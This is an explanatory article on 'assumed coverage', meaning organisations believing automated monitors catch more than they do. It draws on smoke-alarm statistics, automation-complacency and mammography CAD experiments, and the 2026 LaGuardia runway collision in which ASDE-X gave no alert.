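# Assumed coverage: when organisations presume that a monitoring system catches cases it misses

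## What assumed coverage is and how to recognise it

Assumed coverage is an organisation's belief that an automated monitoring system catches all or nearly all the cases the organisation wants caught, when the system misses many of them. Some organisations state the belief in a policy. Others show it only by what they stop doing, as when a manager cancels a manual check on the assumption that the system would have raised an alert. Assumed coverage occurs in aviation, medicine, pipeline operation and criminal justice, usually under other names. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term automation complacency when someone checks an automated system less often than its failures warrant, and omission error when someone fails to notice a problem because the automation did not point it out. Both terms describe an individual's attention, whereas assumed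 coverage concerns the gap between the share of cases the system catches and the share the organisation believes it catches.

### One smoke alarm in one room

A house has a single smoke alarm, in the living room. The alarm is a monitor, which is an automated system that watches a stream of cases and raises an alert on some of them. A relevant case is one that the owner wants caught, whether or not the monitor catches it. Here, that means every fire in the house, including one that starts in a bedroom behind a closed door. Coverage is the share of relevant cases for which an alert reaches a person. A miss is a relevant case for which no alert reaches anyone. If smoke from the bedroom fire never gets to the living room, the fire is a miss, even though the alarm works properly.

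Recall (known as sensitivity in medicine) is a narrower measure than coverage. It is the share of relevant cases reaching the monitor that the monitor flags. A smoke alarm that sounds every time smoke enters the living room has a recall of 100%, but it may cover only a small part of the house.

An owner who goes to bed without looking around because the alarm is quiet is relying on silence, which means treating the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) make much the same distinction in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, using "reliance" for not acting while no alert sounds and "compliance" for acting when one does.

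This can be reasonable. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) explains that trouble is more probable when a reliable alarm sounds and less probable when it does not, so a rational user should be slower to suspect trouble while the alarm is quiet. How much slower depends on how many cases the monitor misses and how common relevant cases are.

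The Apple Watch can alert wearers to possible high blood pressure, but the absence of an alert can be weak evidence that a wearer doesn't have it. According to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood* (2026), Apple's validation work found that about 59% of people with undiagnosed hypertension would get no alert, while about 8% of people without hypertension would get a false one. Among adults aged 60 and over with no known hypertension, 45% have it. Out of 1,000 such people, about 266 of the 450 with hypertension would get no alert, as would about 506 of the 550 without it. Of these 772 people, 34% have hypertension, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability from 45% to 34%. For adults under 30, the probability falls by less, from 14% to 10%, but they are much less likely to have hypertension.

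### Three conditions for an alert to arrive

A monitor alerts someone to a case only if the case reaches the monitor, the monitor can recognise it, and the monitor is running and its alert is delivered. The bedroom fire fails the first condition. A fire whose smoke reaches the sensor but is too thin to set it off fails the second. An alarm with a flat battery fails the third, as does one that sounds in an empty house.

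Because a case must pass all three, the losses multiply. Suppose that 1,000 relevant cases occur in a year.

| Step | Cases remaining | Lost at this step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant cases | 1,000 | | |
| Received by the monitor | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Recognised | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Alert delivered | 648 | 72 | 90% |

Coverage is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 65%. Recall is 720 out of 900, or 80%. A test of the product would give the recall figure, because a tester feeds cases to the monitor and counts how many it flags. A buyer who mistakes recall for coverage will expect 200 misses a year, but there will be 352. Even a perfect detector, with 100% recall, would raise coverage only to 81%, because 100 cases would still never reach the monitor and a tenth of the alerts would still be lost.

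This mistake is easy to make because "sensitivity" has two meanings. A public-health glossary, *Definitions of system attributes*, uses it for the proportion of cases of a disease that a whole surveillance system detects, which is close to coverage. For a single diagnostic test, the same word means recall. Readers can't interpret a reported sensitivity of 80% unless they know which cases it is a percentage of.

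Alerts that nobody answers are a further loss and should be counted separately. If staff act on 600 of the 648 alerts, coverage is still 65%, but only 60% of relevant cases get a response. The 48 unanswered alerts need a different fix, such as more staff or fewer false alarms, than the 352 cases that triggered no alert.

Real smoke alarms fail in roughly these ways. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), covers the 26,180 dwelling fires that fire services in England attended in the year to March 2026. A smoke alarm sounded and raised the alarm in 48% of them. In 23% the home had no alarm, in 19% an alarm was present but did not operate, and in 10% an alarm operated without raising the alarm. Where an alarm did not operate, the smoke did not reach the detector in 49% of cases and the fire was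 in an area that the system did not cover in a further 17%, so about two thirds of these failures fall under the first condition. Missing and defective batteries, which most people would probably blame, together account for about 5%. The table has no separate line for smoke that reached a working detector without setting it off.

The shares are different for casualties. Among people hurt or killed in fires where the alarm did not operate, battery faults account for about 16% and the two first-condition failures for about 19%, so a count of misses is a poor guide to which misses cause harm. The reasons MHCLG lists for an alarm operating without raising the alarm also include both misses and possible unanswered alerts. "No person in earshot" is a miss, but "occupants did not respond" may mean that people received the alert and did not act on it. The figures also leave out fires that nobody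 reports to the fire service, such as a pan fire that someone smothers, whether or not an alarm sounded, so the 48% does not measure the coverage of smoke alarms in general.

The third condition can also fail because someone switched the monitor off on purpose. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a design guide for the control room of a particle accelerator, gives the example of an operator who bypassed an alarm, forgot about it, and remembered only when they noticed an irregularity in the system. Operators there have to keep track of bypassed alarms themselves, and those who must bypass many typically write their own lists.

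### Why false alarms come to light and misses do not

When a monitor raises a false alarm, someone looks into it, finds nothing, and complains if it happens too often. The organisation ends up with a record of each false alarm, and often of its cause. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, discusses a nurse who checked a patient repeatedly, and called the physician, because of false heart-monitor alarms. The commentators had studied alarm accuracy in 461 consecutive intensive-care patients over a month and found that a major cause of false alarms was a heartbeat signal too weak on the electrode lead in use. Choosing a better lead could have prevented the nurse's repeated alarms. The commentators could identify this cause because they had the false alarms to examine. If the monitor had failed to flag a dangerous heart rhythm,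 there would have been no alarm to look up.

Designers also have a strong motive to deal with false alarms first, since users will not put up with them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes control of an aircraft to stop it flying into the ground. Pilots' trust in it depended on keeping false alarms very rare.

The trouble is that one common way of removing false alarms creates misses. A simple monitor of the kind that Douer and Meyer model compares a measured value with a fixed cutoff and raises an alert above it. The values for harmless cases and relevant cases overlap, so wherever the cutoff sits, some cases fall on the wrong side. Raise it, and fewer harmless cases set off the alarm, but more relevant ones slip under. An exclusion, meaning a rule that tells the monitor to ignore a group of cases or a kind of signal, can have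 the same effect. Staff notice the improvement at once. Nobody complains about the new misses, because nobody has seen them. (A better sensor, like the better electrode lead, can cut false alarms without this cost, so the trade is common rather than inevitable.)

Misses stay hidden longest when the harm comes late, falls on someone outside the organisation, or is mistaken for something else. People usually notice a house fire even if no alarm went off. But high blood pressure mostly causes no symptoms, and if heart disease follows years later, few people will trace it back to a smartwatch that gave no alert.

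Casual checking does not help much when relevant cases are rare, so counting misses properly takes a method designed for the purpose. If the 1,000 relevant cases from the worked example are part of a stream of 100,000, and the monitor raises no false alarms, the 99,352 cases without an alert contain 352 misses, about one in 280. A manager who carefully examines 100 of these cases, chosen at random, has roughly a 70% chance of finding no misses, and would then probably be more confident in the monitor.

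The points above concern which errors an organisation sees. Experiments on reliance address a separate question, which is how people weigh the errors they do see. Wiczorek and colleagues, for example, told participants after every trial whether they had been right, but in ordinary work people seldom get that feedback after a miss.

### Testing a reported case

A case counts as a documented instance of assumed coverage only if there is evidence of three things. First, staff or managers believed that the monitor's coverage was complete, or much higher than it was. Second, the monitor had a gap. Third, they dropped a check, or never set one up, because they thought the monitor made it unnecessary.

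The belief is hard to establish, because a missed case does not show that anyone expected the monitor to catch it. An organisation may know that its monitor catches 65% of cases and decide that a second check costs too much, which may be a bad decision but involves no false belief. Or the person on duty may have been busy. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, quotes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition, under which complacency rests on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The review also describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to that system. Failure to monitor was the major problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category. A pilot who overlooked something while busy with another task held no particular view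 about what the automation would catch.

Accident investigators have not always kept these apart. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), aviation accident reports have long listed complacency as a cause, and in one survey of leading airline captains more than half thought it the leading cause of accidents. Critics call it a "folk" model, meaning common sense with little scientific support. Defenders of related concepts such as trust and mental workload point to a large body of experiments. The dispute matters less than it may seem for judging a single case, because even if complacency is real, somebody still has to show that it was present at the time.

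Many reported cases show only the gap, because investigators can measure it afterwards by testing the sensor or running the data through the system again. They can establish what people believed about the monitor only if someone wrote it down or asked at the time. In the watch study, for example, researchers combined Apple's error rates with a national health survey and warned that false reassurance could discourage people from having their blood pressure taken with a cuff. The gap is well measured, but the false reassurance and its effect on people's conduct are, so far, reasonable predictions.

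Smoke alarms come a little closer to assumed coverage. In MHCLG's *Fire prevention and protection statistics, England, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), 93% of households reported owning a working smoke alarm, and 18% reported testing it at least once a month. Many of those who test less often must be partly assuming that their alarm works. But they are assuming only that it works, and the survey figures do not show that anyone took fewer precautions as a result.

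The missing evidence can come from several sources. A written policy is the best source when it gives its reasons. For example, a rule that staff need not inspect cases without an alert, because the monitor would have flagged them, records both the belief and the conduct. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the US Army ran its Patriot missile system with how the Navy ran AEGIS, and conclude that an organisation's choices of procedure, doctrine and training can build in over-reliance. A staffing decision, such as ending a night watch once the monitor is installed, is good evidence of conduct but weaker evidence of belief, because the aim may have been to save money. Interviews give direct evidence of belief, but people questioned after an accident know how it turned out and may have a job to protect. Witnesses at an inquest testify under oath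 and face questions from the family's lawyers, which makes it harder to slant their evidence, but an inquest covers one death and their testimony may not reflect what the rest of the organisation thought.

Informal writing from before the event can be better evidence than any of these. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tried the company's Autopilot driving system in the weeks before its first fatal US crash in 2016. He wrote that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and added that he knew this was not a recommended use. He wrote this unprompted, without knowing that a fatal crash would follow. The email shows how comfortable one man was and what he did as a result, but not what he thought Autopilot would fail to detect, and he was not the driver who died.

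### Wrong alerts and ignored alerts

One of two failures often reported alongside assumed coverage is accepting a wrong alert. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters on the strength of a faulty accounting system. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a notable case of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. The harm there came from something the system reported, whereas in assumed coverage people take the lack of a report to mean that nothing is wrong.

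The other is ignoring a correct alert, which commonly happens after too many false ones. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) distinguishes tired operators, who disregard a display that keeps giving false alarms, from complacent ones, who trust the automation too much. For the tired operators, it proposes software that handles more alerts by itself when they are overloaded, but it acknowledges that this can lead to complacency. The design therefore records everything the software handles without the operator seeing it, and requires a person to review a sample from time to time.

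A single accident can contain more than one of these failures. In the 2016 crash, Autopilot missed a white trailer because it did not distinguish it from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several correct alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The miss and his conduct are both on record, but what he believed about the system's ability to detect a trailer has to be inferred from the fact that he was watching a film. He had already disregarded the warnings, so he might have been watching it whatever he believed.

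## Why people and organisations trust a silent monitor

Accident investigators can rarely tell whether someone would have noticed a problem if there had been no monitor. Experimenters can test this by giving the same cases to people with and without a monitor, and choosing in advance which cases it will miss. They can also ask people afterwards how reliable they thought the monitor was. In these experiments, people with a monitor tend to overlook problems that people without one notice. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters to organisations because a remedy for carelessness will not help people who are careful but misled.

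### What people overlook when a monitor is silent

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a simple flight simulation with 80 students. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events over the eight flights. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

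Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, so the events were not hard to see. Skitka counted a miss only when a student did nothing, so neither figure includes events that a student noticed but responded to with the wrong button.

The aid still improved performance overall. On the 88 events it announced correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to about 83 and students without it to about 72. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.67 with the aid and 83.68 without it. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it on nearly four of them. An organisation that compared only the overall scores would see a gain of five points and have no reason to look separately at the six events where the aid was silent.

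Most of these students did not believe that the aid caught everything. Asked afterwards, they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events (the true figure was 94%). Only three of the 40 called it 100% reliable, and even they gave estimates above zero for how often it had failed. Someone who thinks an aid misses one event in five has good reason to watch the gauges, yet the students as a group missed 41% of the unannounced events. How people act when a monitor is silent is therefore weak evidence of what they would say about its coverage.

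Their other answers provide a little more evidence. Students who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). Students who thought the aid had missed many events tended to miss fewer themselves, but this correlation (−0.32) was not statistically significant. Skitka's text describes the second relationship the other way round, which does not fit the negative sign. That relationship would be hard to interpret anyway, because a student who watches the gauges closely will also notice more of the aid's failures.

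*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people took part in four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse than those in the variable group at noticing malfunctions the routine missed. When watching the systems was their only task, people noticed these malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

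A monitor in ordinary use mostly performs much the same from one day to the next, and organisations often install one so that staff can do other work. Detection in the experiments was worst under these conditions. The constant condition also included automation that was constantly poor, so people may become less watchful when performance is steady, even if it is bad. But 20 minutes in a simulator is a short time, and the experiments do not show whether the effect would grow or fade over months in a real job.

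Students in a simulator also have little at stake. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested professionals. CAD software marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and a reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In an earlier UK trial, 50 readers each read 180 cases with and without CAD, and CAD made no significant difference to their accuracy on average. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what readers do when CAD misses a cancer, but the trial contained only about 16 such cases.

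The researchers put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD failed to mark 20 of the cancers, leaving nine of those mammograms with no marks at all and marking only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD, without being told that it would perform much worse than before. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, against 76% with CAD in the trial. To find out whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers had 19 other readers read the same set without CAD. The table gives the share of correct decisions, which means recalling a woman with cancer and not recalling one without.

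| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The cases were difficult. Six experienced readers helped the researchers identify six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. Leaving these out raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with CAD and 54% without, so a gap of about 20 points remains. All 20 readers with CAD missed two of the cancers. Six of the readers without CAD found one of these, and four found the other.

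The comparison was not randomised, since the second group was recruited only after the first had produced its surprising results. Differences in qualifications probably don't explain the gap, because the group with CAD had more radiologists (12 of 20 readers, compared with 6 of 19 without CAD). A more serious worry is that the group with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women without cancer and women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly. These readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The gap widens from 9 points for correctly marked cancers to 25 for unmarked ones, which suggests that the missing marks had an effect. But the unmarked cancers were also the hardest to see, and a general reluctance to recall might affect those cases most.

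Another mammography study, reported by Patient Care Online, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Radiologists identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it. Detection barely changed for marked cancers (82.7% to 83.1%) or overall (63.2% to 62%). As in the flight simulation, the overall score shows little of what happens on cases the monitor misses.

### What alarms and silence tell people

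Meyer introduced the distinction between acting on an alarm (compliance) and doing nothing because there isn't one (reliance). *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) adds that someone who takes no action while the monitor is silent is relying on it only if the silence is the reason. A person who was looking elsewhere and would have done nothing anyway is not relying on the monitor.

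Compliance and reliance should respond to different errors, as an example shows. Suppose that 1% of cases are relevant, and that the monitor flags 80% of these and 5% of harmless cases. The next table gives the probability that a case is relevant after an alarm and after silence, and how both change if the manufacturer halves one kind of error.

| Monitor | Relevant, given an alarm | Relevant, given silence |
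|---|---|---|
| As described | 13.9% | 0.21% |
| Half as many false alarms | 24.4% | 0.21% |
| Half as many misses | 15.4% | 0.11% |

Cutting false alarms makes an alarm much more worth acting on, and cutting misses makes silence twice as reassuring. Each change barely affects the meaning of the other signal, so a sensible person would use the false-alarm rate to decide how seriously to take an alarm and the miss rate to decide how far to relax during a silence.

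But staff seldom hear about misses, so nothing corrects their reliance. For example, CAD missed about 30% of cancers in the trial and two thirds of those in the new set. Ten of the 20 mammogram readers returned a questionnaire about the differences. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting. Ten replies are not many, but these were experienced professionals, and some thought CAD had improved when it was missing more cancers.

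A monitor with a low cutoff raises more false alarms but misses fewer cases, so its silence can be quite informative. An earlier evaluation of the CAD software used in the trial had put its sensitivity at around 90%, with an average of about two marks per case. Each set of 60 cases in the trial contained only one or two cancers with no marks at all, alongside 6 to 11 unmarked cases without cancer. Depending on the set, between 8% and 25% of unmarked cases were cancers, compared with 25% to 42% of all cases, so readers had good reason to treat an unmarked mammogram as less suspicious. Nobody had warned them that 9 of the 27 unmarked cases in the new set, or 33%, were cancers.

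A further analysis of the trial suggests that many readers had formed this habit, and that it often helped them. Readers made different decisions on the same case with and without CAD about 28% of the time. When they had been unsure about a woman who did not have cancer, they tended to come closer to the right answer with CAD. Alberdi and colleagues think the absence of marks reassured them, but accept that some of the changes may be random, since experts often change their minds on a second look. If they are right, the same habit spared some healthy women a recall and led readers to pass over unmarked cancers.

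### Whether complacency explains it

The behaviour in these experiments is usually called complacency, but Alberdi and colleagues point out in their 2009 review that researchers do not agree on what complacency is or how to measure it. Most descriptions include contentment, a lack of awareness of danger, and a failure to look carefully at the raw data, meaning the gauges or images that people could have checked themselves.

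Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object that the word "complacency" only relabels the outcome. An investigator learns that an operator overlooked a failure, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the oversight. This explains nothing without evidence of complacency apart from the oversight.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have a different objection. They argue that the word "complacency" blames people for sensible sampling. Anyone with several things to watch has to divide their time between them and will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A student who reliably glanced at it every 20 seconds would still miss about half of the unannounced events. Calling this student complacent requires showing that they should have looked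 more often, which depends on what else they had to do and how often the aid failed. If the aid announces 94 out of 100 events, checking the gauges is useful far less often than it would be without an aid.

In Skitka's comparison, students without the aid steered the same aircraft and missed only 3% of the six events, so it was possible to look often enough. Wickens and Dixon, whose argument the 2009 review describes, think that people know an aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it to save mental effort for other work. This would explain why students who estimated the aid's coverage at only 81% still relied on it. It also fits Parasuraman's finding that people noticed failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do.

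Some of Skitka's other measurements fit less well with the idea that students with the aid were saving their effort for steering. If they were, they should have steered better, but there was no significant difference. They also did not report trying less hard or finding the task easier. They may have saved too little effort for it to show up, or they may not have used what they saved.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to the critics with an account based on attention. If complacency is a matter of where people direct their attention when tasks compete for it, it need not be a character flaw, and researchers can look for it before anything goes wrong. They can compare how often someone looks at a gauge with how often the job requires it. That would meet Dekker and Hollnagel's objection, because the miss itself would no longer be the evidence. It would not fully meet the sampling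 objection, because somebody still has to work out how often the job requires a look.

To decide how much time to spend checking for cases a monitor misses, operators need to know its miss rate, which they usually have no means of measuring. An operator who believes that a monitor misses one case in a thousand, and divides their time accordingly, may be behaving sensibly given that figure. If the monitor really misses one in three, the manufacturer or the managers who bought it would usually have been the ones in a position to find out. Moray similarly argues that the fault often lies in the tool and not in the person using it.

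### How a monitor can mislead careful people

The 2009 review describes several ways in which a monitor can cause omission errors even by people who are working hard and may not trust it. In earlier mammography research by the same team, CAD seemed to affect the decisions of readers who said they mistrusted it.

One way a monitor can do harm is by adding work. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts, and each takes time to deal with. Radiologists like to work out why a mark is there before they dismiss it, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. They may also dismiss a correct mark if it sits among obviously false ones, so a monitor can do harm even on a case it gets right. The lower figure for correctly marked cancers in the 2004 table, 81% against 90%, is consistent with this, but the difference was not statistically significant.

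CAD can also lead to missed cancers because a clinic can only recall so many women. Suppose the limit is 50 out of every 1,000, and a reader working alone already recalls 50. CAD's marks then draw the reader's attention to 12 more women who seem to need tests. To stay within the limit, the reader has to leave out 12 of the original 50, probably borderline cases without a mark. If one of those 12 has cancer, the clinic has missed a cancer that the reader would have caught without CAD. The reader may have examined her mammogram as carefully as ever but required stronger signs before recalling her. The clinic might still find more cancers in total than before.

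Readers can also treat a missing mark as evidence that an area is normal. The designers of CAD intended its marks to draw attention to areas that a reader might overlook, and left the reader to judge what was there. Readers were therefore not supposed to reverse a decision to recall a patient if they had made it before seeing the marks. But a reader who is unsure about a faint abnormality may be reassured that CAD has not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues had reasons to believe that this happened with some of the cancers in their experiment. If so, the readers noticed those cancers but dismissed them because CAD had not marked them, and the errors were not caused by a lack of vigilance.

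Alberdi and colleagues think that people who are very uncertain may rely on a monitor more than they normally would, even if they consider it unreliable. They found evidence for this with cancers that were hard to detect. If they are right, the monitor has the most influence on difficult cases, which may well be difficult for the monitor too.

Organisations need to know which of these mechanisms is at work, because a remedy for one may have no effect on another. For example, a clinic might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see any marks. That should help if readers stop searching once they see a blank image. It would not help with readers who have already become stricter in their first look because they expect CAD to catch the rest, and the extra step could add to their time pressure. The review bases these mechanisms on its authors' own experiments and earlier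 research, and describes the list as probably incomplete. It does not measure how common each mechanism is, so an organisation would have to observe its own staff to find out.

The effects may also be uneven. A medical aid could lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, if it tends to miss their disease. It could also make most doctors better and a few worse. An organisation that looks only at the average would count either result as a success, and might be right in terms of total harm, but it would still have introduced new misses that nobody there knew about.

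### From one person to an organisation

An obvious safeguard is a second person watching. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, using the same simulation and again leaving six events unannounced. In each pair, a pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while a co-pilot helped watch for events and worked on multiplication problems. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

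Across all the crews, the average was 1.85 misses out of six unannounced events, or 31%, and having a second person made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six events. Prompting people to verify the aid's instructions also made no significant difference, nor did training that explained omission errors in advance.

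One possible explanation is social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. But the co-pilots also had sums to do, and those who noticed something had to rely on the pilot to press the button, so loafing may not be the full explanation. The result also does not prove that a second person adds nothing. A parallel study with professional pilots found similar errors in two-person crews, but it did not include pilots flying alone for comparison.

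Alberdi and colleagues suggest that just knowing a computer is also watching can lead people to do less, much as knowing a co-worker is watching does. On this view, a person with a monitor acts like one of two people sharing a task, and the errors of the person and the monitor are not independent.

Organisations are likely to assume that staff will catch the cases a monitor misses as often as they would without it. The UK mammography trial tested whether less qualified readers, helped by CAD, could replace a radiologist as the second of two readers. Someone planning such a change might estimate the missed cancers from the number CAD fails to mark and the share of those that readers find without it. In the 2004 experiment, readers without CAD recalled 46 out of every 100 unmarked cancers. The planner would expect the same number with CAD, but readers who had it recalled only 21. A hospital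 that planned to replace ward observations with cameras could likewise overestimate how much the remaining nurses would notice.

Planners may also count on people taking over if the monitor breaks down. This assumes that staff can still do the job unaided, but long use of a monitor could weaken that ability. The experiments above can't show whether it does, because they compare people over a few hours at most. In the 2004 experiment, 11 of the 19 readers without CAD had used it earlier in the trial, and the group still found more cancers than the readers who had it, so brief use evidently did not greatly reduce their skill. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without the monitor before and after a long period of using it. They would also need a comparison group that never used it, since patients, equipment and workload could change in the meantime.

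Routine reports tend to make an organisation more confident than its evidence allows. The simplest figure for a monitoring team to report is the number of cases it caught, which would be 648 in the earlier example of 1,000 relevant cases a year. Suppose that this figure falls to 500 the following year. The number of relevant cases may have dropped by 23%, or there may still be 1,000 of them, with coverage down from 65% to 50%. The report looks the same either way, and managers who trust the monitor will be inclined to choose the first explanation.

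Public-health reviewers in the United States faced the same ambiguity daily. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University checks up to five million data points a day, including counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, for signs of outbreaks and reporting errors. It first tried a conventional system, which raised an alert whenever a figure differed enough from its recent average. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) report in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* that this produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, most of them of little interest. When reviewers saw only uninteresting alerts, they couldn't tell whether nothing important had happened that day or the thresholds were wrong.

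The same uncertainty that leads some people to trust a monitor led these reviewers to stop using the alerts. Instead of assuming that all was well, they went back to inspecting the data by hand, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. They still missed important events, particularly in smaller regions and in the kinds of data that their software did not display first.

Retuning the thresholds did not help much either. Joshi and colleagues point out that people tend to adjust a monitor until its alerts match their expectations, and it then catches the kinds of event they already know about. It misses other kinds, so nothing prompts anyone to adjust it again.

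The group eventually replaced the alerts with a ranked list, in which AI software scores each stream of data by how far it departs from what the reviewers would expect. The list always has something at the top, so a reviewer can look at the first few entries and, if even those are dull, decide whether to go on. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand, with up to 49 in a session where they had previously found one or two. However, only three reviewers took part, and the team that built the system also evaluated it. The 54-fold figure also covers only the events reviewers found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Dull entries at the top of the list indicate that there is no outbreak only if the software would have ranked a real one above them.

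## Finding the cases a system never receives

Some relevant cases never reach the monitor, such as a conviction that a court never sent to a criminal-records database. An organisation can often find these cases by comparing the cases the monitor receives with a list from another source, without knowing how the monitor works.

### Comparing the monitor with an independent list

The procedure has five steps:

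1. Write down who or what the monitor should watch.
2. Get a list of them from a source that does not depend on the monitor.
3. Compare that list with what the monitor receives.
4. List every exclusion, with the reason for it and the name of the person responsible.
5. Repeat the comparison after each change to a data feed.

The description in step 1 should be based on the monitor's purpose, not its settings. The owner of the house with one smoke alarm wants to know about a fire in any room. If she writes down "the living room" because the alarm is there, the comparison won't reveal that the other rooms are uncovered. Settings can also depart from official rules. Scoop's *Recall For Repeat Cervical Smear* reports an earlier ruling in New Zealand that the National Screening Unit should have had a system to keep its register's computer rules consistent with its screening guidelines.

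A list is independent of a monitoring system if a fault that hides a case from the system would not also remove it from the list. An app that shows every smoke alarm in a house can't be used to find the rooms without one, so the owner needs a floor plan. An employer could use payroll records to check a system that monitors staff accounts, but would need a second source for contractors, who aren't on the payroll.

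Comparing totals is quicker than comparing entries, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients in beds and its monitoring system shows 400 patients. If 20 of those entries belong to people who have gone home, 20 patients in beds are missing from the system. Comparing names would find all 40 errors.

People usually add an exclusion for a sensible reason, such as cutting false alarms or launching a system on time. The reason may later stop applying, but the exclusion stays because nobody has the job of removing it. It helps to record how many cases each exclusion removes and to give temporary exclusions an end date.

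### LaGuardia: seven vehicles without transponders

Late on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The truck was leading a group of emergency vehicles to another aircraft. A controller had cleared the jet to land and then, about two minutes later, cleared the truck to cross in front of it.

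The control tower has a monitoring system for this situation called ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X). The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes how it works. The system combines data from a ground radar, sensors that pick up transponder signals, and other air traffic control computers. It displays the positions of aircraft and vehicles to controllers and gives an alert they can see and hear when it detects a possible collision.

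To predict a collision, ASDE-X needs a track for each of the two objects involved. A track links an object's successive positions so the system can estimate where the object is heading. Transponders make tracking easier because their signals identify the vehicle. Radar shows only that something is at a certain spot, so the system has to determine whether it is detecting the same object as a moment ago, which is harder when several vehicles are close together.

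Seven emergency vehicles gathered on the taxiway that night, and none had a transponder. The radar detected them intermittently, and their targets kept merging and separating. ASDE-X could not establish high-confidence tracks, and its display showed two targets for the seven vehicles. The part of the system that predicts collisions never received a usable track for the truck, so it could not predict a conflict with the jet, and the system gave no alert.

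Comparing the airport's list of emergency vehicles with its list of transponders would have revealed more than checking the system's maintenance, which was not the problem. Technicians had carried out the weekly preventive tasks the day before. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, saw no indication that any of LaGuardia's fire and rescue vehicles had a transponder. In AviationPros' *Port Authority Fire Truck in Fatal LaGuardia Airport Crash*, a source at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs the airport, said that its emergency vehicles had never had transponders and that no rule required them.

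Ten months earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had urged airports to deal with this. Its notice of 12 May 2025, *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025), recommended that airports with ASDE-X put transmitters on their own vehicles and encourage their use on other vehicles that enter runways and taxiways. Federal grants could help pay for the transmitters. The notice was advisory, so airports could decline, but many did fit them, according to Shipkowski's *Trackers will be added to emergency vehicles at LaGuardia* (2026).

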